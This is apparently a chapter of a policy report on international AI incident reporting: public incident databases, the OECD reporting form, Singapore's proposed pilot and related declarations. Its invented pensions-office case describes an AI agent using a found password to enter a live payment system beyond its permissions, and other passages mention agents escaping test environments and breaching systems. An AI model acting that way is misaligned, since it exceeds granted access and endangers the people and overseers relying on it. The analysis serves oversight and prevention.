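A regulator that can't obtain confidential AI incident reports can still search two public collections, the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD. Both rely mainly on news stories, so they contain little about failures that no journalist heard of, such as a mistake a ministry clerk caught in time. In October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot in which governments would share such cases with one another. Other leaders have since promised talks, but the hosts of the meeting where he proposed the pilot did not say they had accepted it.

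### Records made from news

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020. Anyone can submit a link to a news story or another published account. Editors decide whether the account describes an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. If it does, they open a new incident or add the account to an existing one, so twenty articles about one driverless car crash count as one incident with twenty reports.

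The OECD uses software for most of this work. Its monitor takes articles from a commercial news-monitoring service, picks out those about AI failures and groups the ones that seem to describe the same event. It separates incidents, in which AI led to harm, from hazards, in which harm was plausible but did not happen. The OECD now lists the monitor as the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor on its website, where *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* appeared.

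Software can read far more articles than volunteers can, but it makes mistakes in grouping them by event, and the total count can be fairly accurate even when many records are wrong. Suppose it collects stories about 100 events, splits 15 of them into two records each, and merges another ten into five records. The monitor would then show 110 events, which is only 10% too high, although a quarter of the events are wrongly recorded.

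By 2025 the AI Incident Database held more than 1,000 incidents. Stanford University's AI Index used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before. The OECD's monitor counts many more, mainly because it uses software to search for them. Neither database's trend shows how much more often AI fails, because journalists have also become more interested in AI failures. Publicity about AI agents escaping their test environments in 2026 will probably raise the counts, just as publicity about a medicine's side effect raises the number of reports about that medicine.

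News coverage also distorts comparisons between countries. In a hypothetical example, two countries each have 100 AI incidents in a year. In the first, newspapers report 30 of them in English, and the database picks up 80% of those, or 24. In the second, newspapers report 10 in a language that the search handles less well, and the database picks up 40%, or four. The first country appears to have six times as many incidents. The example is plausible because the OECD originally built its monitor on English-language articles.

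Severity also affects which incidents newspapers cover. They are likely to report a death or a fake video of a politician, but may not report a benefits program that sends 50 letters to the wrong addresses. Near misses are the least likely to be covered because they caused no harm. A collection built from newspapers therefore contains few of the minor cases that might reveal a pattern before anyone is hurt.

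For the most advanced models, the databases also depend on what companies choose to disclose. Fischer and Presta observe that companies now decide how, when and what to report after a breakout. GovAI found that the public learned of recent incidents through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, the companies their agents had breached, and government evaluators. Anthropic's model filed its first visa applications in May 2026, but the company did not disclose them until October, so a database editor relying on news reports would have learned of them five months late.

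Even news stories published soon after an incident seldom give the model's version, instructions or permissions. Readers of an AI incident record often learn only who was harmed and which company's name was on the product, whereas a nuclear event report gives plant engineers the cause and the remedy.

The records can still help an official who is about to buy an AI system and wants to know what has gone wrong with it elsewhere, since searching them takes a few minutes and requires no password. But finding nothing is weak evidence that the product is safe, especially if its other customers are small or work in languages with little press coverage. There is better evidence that researchers use the databases than that regulators do. The AI Index, for example, used the records, but to count incidents, not to decide about a product. Anyone can read the databases without reporting back, so there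 is no count of the decisions they inform comparable to WHO's count of the registrations that followed from its medicine assessments.

### The OECD's common form

The OECD has also designed a form that governments could use to record incidents directly. It first agreed on definitions of incidents and hazards, then published a common reporting framework in February 2025. The framework has 29 items in eight groups, and only seven items are compulsory. The groups cover the event itself, the harm, the people affected, the industry, the data, the model, the task it was performing, and other information. A country can add questions to suit its own laws and still produce records that can be compared with those of other countries.

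Mathias Cormann, who heads the OECD, has promoted the idea since then. At a session on international coordination in February 2026, he called coordinated transparency and incident reporting the most critical safety infrastructure to develop now, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. The OECD also runs the similarly named Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework, which developers use to describe how they manage risks in general. It doesn't require them to report each incident.

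A short compulsory part is sensible because an office that has just had a failure may know little about the model. But two valid records may then have only seven items in common. If one names the model and the other doesn't, a reader can't tell whether they describe the same fault.

Officials also need examples of how to use shared categories. Without examples, they may misfile AI incidents, as some misfiled decisions on modified crops in the Biosafety Clearing-House. One official might classify an AI agent's use of a forgotten password as a cybersecurity breach, while another might classify it as a loss of control. Before a registry launches, its organisers could give officials in several countries the same ten invented cases and compare the forms they fill in, much as the AI safety institutes tested the same model to compare their methods.

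Even with a form, governments would still have to decide who must file records, who may see them and who will read them.

### From New York to Paris in seven weeks

On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, representatives of 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint declaration led by Norway and Finland (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The signatories asked companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access. They also asked UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance.

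The declaration mentions incidents only briefly, in a sentence calling on governments and regional organisations to strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents". The same sentence covers access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation for countries in all regions. The declaration sets no deadline, does not define an incident, and does not legally bind its signatories.

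Kenya and South Africa were among the first signatories, but the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, were not. The day after the declaration, President Trump told the General Assembly that he would not stifle the growth of AI and repeated his view that warnings about its safety are a hoax, as AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026) reports. Other governments could still start an exchange. A ministry in Iceland can describe what an American model did to its records without US permission. Finding out why would be harder, because the developer holds much of the evidence.

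Norway and Finland hosted a virtual meeting of 22 countries and the Commission on 28 October. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) summarises Wong's argument there. He said that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, but that governments, businesses and other users also encounter serious failures and near misses. These may fall below existing reporting thresholds but still contain lessons for others.

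Wong compared this with aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as accidents. Six weeks earlier, his digital minister, Josephine Teo, had made a broader comparison that is closer to how aviation became safe. She pointed to the thousands of standards for building and servicing aircraft, running airports and training staff (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*).

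Comparing the pilot with Wei and Heim's seven design choices shows roughly how much of it exists. Details of the proposal come from the article about Wong's speech and from EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026).

| Choice | What Wong proposed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning and prevention | Whether a regulator may use a report to punish a company |
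| Actors | Governments, businesses and other users as sources; participating countries exchange the information | Which office files and reads, and whether developers receive reports |
| Type of incident | Serious failures | The categories, which participants would agree first |
| Level of risk | Harm and near misses | How serious a near miss has to be |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | What happens if a participant files nothing |
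| Anonymity | Secure exchange that respects security and commercial sensitivities | Whether other countries learn the names of the reporter and the product |
| Action afterwards | Steps to prevent similar incidents elsewhere | Who checks that anyone took them |

Wong did not propose a secretariat, a budget, a working language or a deadline for reports. Some of these omissions were deliberate, because he wanted participants to test what works and find the practical difficulties before they considered a wider scheme. He also suggested that small groups of interested countries from different regions develop the tools and build on existing efforts. The OECD's form would be an obvious place to start.

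Finland and Norway announced afterwards that experts from interested countries would discuss ways to make AI safer, but gave no timetable. A different group took up the subject in Paris on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories. The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but not Google or Meta. Five of the countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had also been among the first signatories in September. Singapore is not on the Paris list.

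The Paris signatories were firmer about evaluations than about incidents. They agreed to publish non-sensitive findings from their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include test tools and results. That would go further than the AI safety institutes' exercise reports, most of which don't connect scores with named models. The signatories only "recognize the value of" aligning their incident categories and sharing timely information about incidents, and of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Wong's pilot could be such a mechanism, but the Paris text doesn't mention it.

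*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French organization CeSIA complained that the Paris text lacks teeth. This is true in that nobody can enforce it. But the nuclear exchange is also voluntary, and it has assigned readers and a yearly meeting about the reports. The Paris group has so far announced neither, which may turn out to be a greater weakness than the lack of enforcement.

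Norway has the best opportunity to keep the subject under discussion. It will focus mainly on frontier AI safety when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland and Latvia also signed the September declaration. These countries might be able to start a small pilot sooner than all 22 signatories could, although they would not be the cross-regional group Wong had in mind.

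### Which incidents need an urgent warning

Most near misses can wait for a monthly summary, but a few call for a warning the same day. Designers of escalation criteria for AI incidents have borrowed WHO's test for disease outbreaks, in which two yeses out of four are enough. Adapted to AI, the questions might read like this:

- Did the event cause serious harm, or could it easily have done so?
- Was the system's behaviour unusual or unexpected?
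- Do people in other countries use the same model or product?
- Are other countries likely to restrict the product?

The third question separates urgent outbreaks from local ones, but it does little to separate urgent AI incidents from local ones. An infection may stay in one valley, whereas a developer often releases the same model in dozens of countries on one day. If the answer is nearly always yes, any unexpected behaviour would meet the test, and readers would soon receive more urgent warnings than they could handle. It might be better to ask whether the same failure could be happening elsewhere unnoticed.

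The Paris signatories had a narrower set of events in mind: serious cyber incidents, control incidents, and other important signs that serious harm may follow. This could include some near misses, but someone must judge which of them are signs that serious harm may follow. An analyst who has seen five similar reports from different countries can do this more easily than a ministry that has seen one strange event, which is a reason to collect reports of minor incidents too.

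The answer to the fourth question also differs for AI. When Uganda reported Ebola, other countries restricted its travellers. If a small country reports a faulty AI agent, any restriction will mostly hurt the supplier, which is probably foreign. Countries that only use AI therefore have less to lose by reporting than countries with outbreaks do, although a minister may still dislike the publicity. Governments that host large developers have more reason not to report.

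### A near miss at a pensions office

This case is invented, and so are all its figures. The staff hours are rough estimates meant to show where the work falls.

Suppose a country of 900,000 people has joined the pilot, along with 21 others. Its pensions office uses a foreign supplier's AI agent to prepare changes to pensioners' bank details. The agent is supposed to work in a practice copy of the payment system, where a supervisor checks the changes before anyone enters them in the live one. One Thursday, while the practice copy is offline, the agent finds a saved password in a shared folder, logs in to the live system and enters 140 changes, many with the wrong account number.

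On Friday a payments clerk sees that all 140 changes carry the name of a colleague who is on leave. She calls the IT officer, who switches off the agent, restores the old details from a backup and saves the activity logs. The next payments go out on Monday, so nobody loses money. The American laws on reporting AI incidents would not apply, because they cover developers of frontier models, and the agent harmed nobody.

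The clerk caught the errors partly by luck. If the colleague had been at work, the clerk might have assumed that he had made the changes. The office would then have heard about the errors from angry pensioners, and there would have been no near miss to report.

The pilot has no form yet, so the officer uses the eight groups of the OECD's.

| Part of the form | What the office can enter by the following Tuesday |
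|---|---|
| The event | Dates, a description, and how the clerk noticed |
| Harm | None; 140 people could have missed a pension payment |
| People affected | Pensioners |
| Industry | Public administration |
| Data | The records that the agent opened; not the supplier's own instructions to the agent |
| Model | The product's name; the underlying model and version are unknown until the supplier replies |
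| Task and output | The intended task, and a log of the changes |
| Other information | The saved password, the repair, and whether the supplier knows |

The office can complete most of the form without help. The main missing detail is which model the agent uses, which matters because several suppliers may have built products on the same one. The supplier might refuse to name the model or take weeks to answer, so the office should file what it has and add the rest later. The officer also can't explain why the agent looked for a password instead of stopping. The supplier or the developer would have to examine the logs to find out.

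The head of the office may hesitate over what to disclose. Fraudsters could exploit a report that the payment system was open to anyone who found a password, so the office should close that gap before it files. Removing the office's name from the report would protect it only a little, because a country this small has only one pensions office. The contract may also forbid customers from discussing faults in the product.

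| Step | Who does it | Estimated staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the changes and raise the alarm | Payments clerk | 0.5 |
| Stop the agent, restore the records, save the logs | IT officer | 6 |
| Decide whether to report, and check the contract | Head of office and a lawyer | 3 |
| Ask the supplier about the model | IT officer | 1 |
| Fill in the form | IT officer | 2 |
| Check the report, remove personal details and send it | National focal point | 2 |
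| Read the report | One official in each of the 21 other countries | 10.5 in total |
| Check for the same problem | IT staff in four countries that use the agent | 16 in total |

The country would have to take the first two steps even without a pilot, so reporting adds about eight hours of work. The other countries spend a combined 26.5 hours, more than three times as much.

A recipient can do something useful within a week without expertise in AI. On Monday the focal point asks which ministries use the product. This step may take longest if nobody keeps a list. By Wednesday IT staff can search shared folders for saved passwords and make sure the agent's account can't reach live systems. On Thursday they check recent changes for any the agent made without approval. On Friday the focal point tells the exchange what they found. The recipient can't repair the model, so the report also has to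 reach the supplier and the developer.

By the four questions above, the report would probably deserve an urgent warning, because the behaviour was unexpected and four other countries use the same product. But the potential harm was moderate, and a recipient would lose little by reading about it a few days later, so the borrowed test may be too sensitive for this kind of event.

Reading the reports from a successful pilot would take a lot of staff time. If each of the 22 countries filed 50 reports a year, each would receive 1,050 from the others. At half an hour per report, reading them would take each country 525 hours a year, roughly a third of a full-time post. The total for all 22 countries would be 11,550 hours a year.

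A small central team could reduce this workload. If it read all 1,100 reports once and passed on the most useful tenth, it would need 550 hours, and each country would need about 53 hours to read the selection. The total would fall to about 1,700 hours. Small countries would gain the most because they could not spare a third of a post, but they would depend on the team's judgement, as health ministries depend on WHO's. The team would also need money, and nobody has yet offered any for the pilot.

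### Could the people who matter just talk to each other?

Sceptics can reasonably ask whether governments need a registry at all. A handful of companies build the most capable models, and only their engineers can repair them. Those companies already exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, and the AI safety institutes have their own network. Making a phone call is faster than filing a form, and a few people who trust one another may say things they wouldn't put in a record that 22 governments can read. In the weeks after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts without a registry.

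Governments are also building direct links between institutes. Three days after the Paris meeting, British and Norwegian ministers signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute and its counterpart, AI Norway, intend to share good practice in testing and knowledge about the abilities and risks of advanced models. The statement creates no obligations, and the cooperation depends on available resources. It doesn't mention incident reports, though officials who speak regularly would probably pass on serious news.

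However, direct contact works badly for anyone who isn't on the list of people to call. OpenAI sent its notice about the breach of an Australian government portal to a general public inbox, although Australia has an AI safety institute that belongs to the network. Countries without an institute can expect even less direct contact. Of the 20 countries that first signed the September declaration, only Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore are members of the network in their own right, while several others are represented only through the European Union.

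Developers also don't see everything that happens when customers use their models. In the pensions case, the developer might never hear about the incident unless the supplier passed it on. If the supplier had used a model that anyone can download, there might be no developer watching. Developers can't discuss failures that none of them knows about. Wong's proposal is most useful here because it starts with the users.

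Phone calls also leave no record that others can search. Hoefer argues that governments and companies will deal with AI harms more easily if they work from a shared factual record. If five offices in five countries each phone a supplier about a misused password, the supplier can treat every call as an isolated customer mistake. If the offices also recorded the incidents in one registry, a sixth office could see the pattern before buying the product.

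Direct contact is better for emergencies, such as an agent attacking another company's systems. The people who can stop it should call one another first and write the record afterwards. A registry is better for cases like the pensions office, where the report isn't urgent and its readers don't know in advance that they need it. A sensible pilot could therefore leave emergencies to direct contact and begin with a single kind of case, such as AI agents acting outside their permissions in public services. Officials in most countries would recognise the situation, and few of the reports would contain dangerous technical details.

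A narrow pilot would also be easier to judge. Participants could require each recipient to answer every report in one of three ways: we don't use this product, we checked and found nothing, or we changed something. Answering would take a minute. After a year, the organisers could count how many reports had led to a change and in which countries, which neither public database makes possible now.
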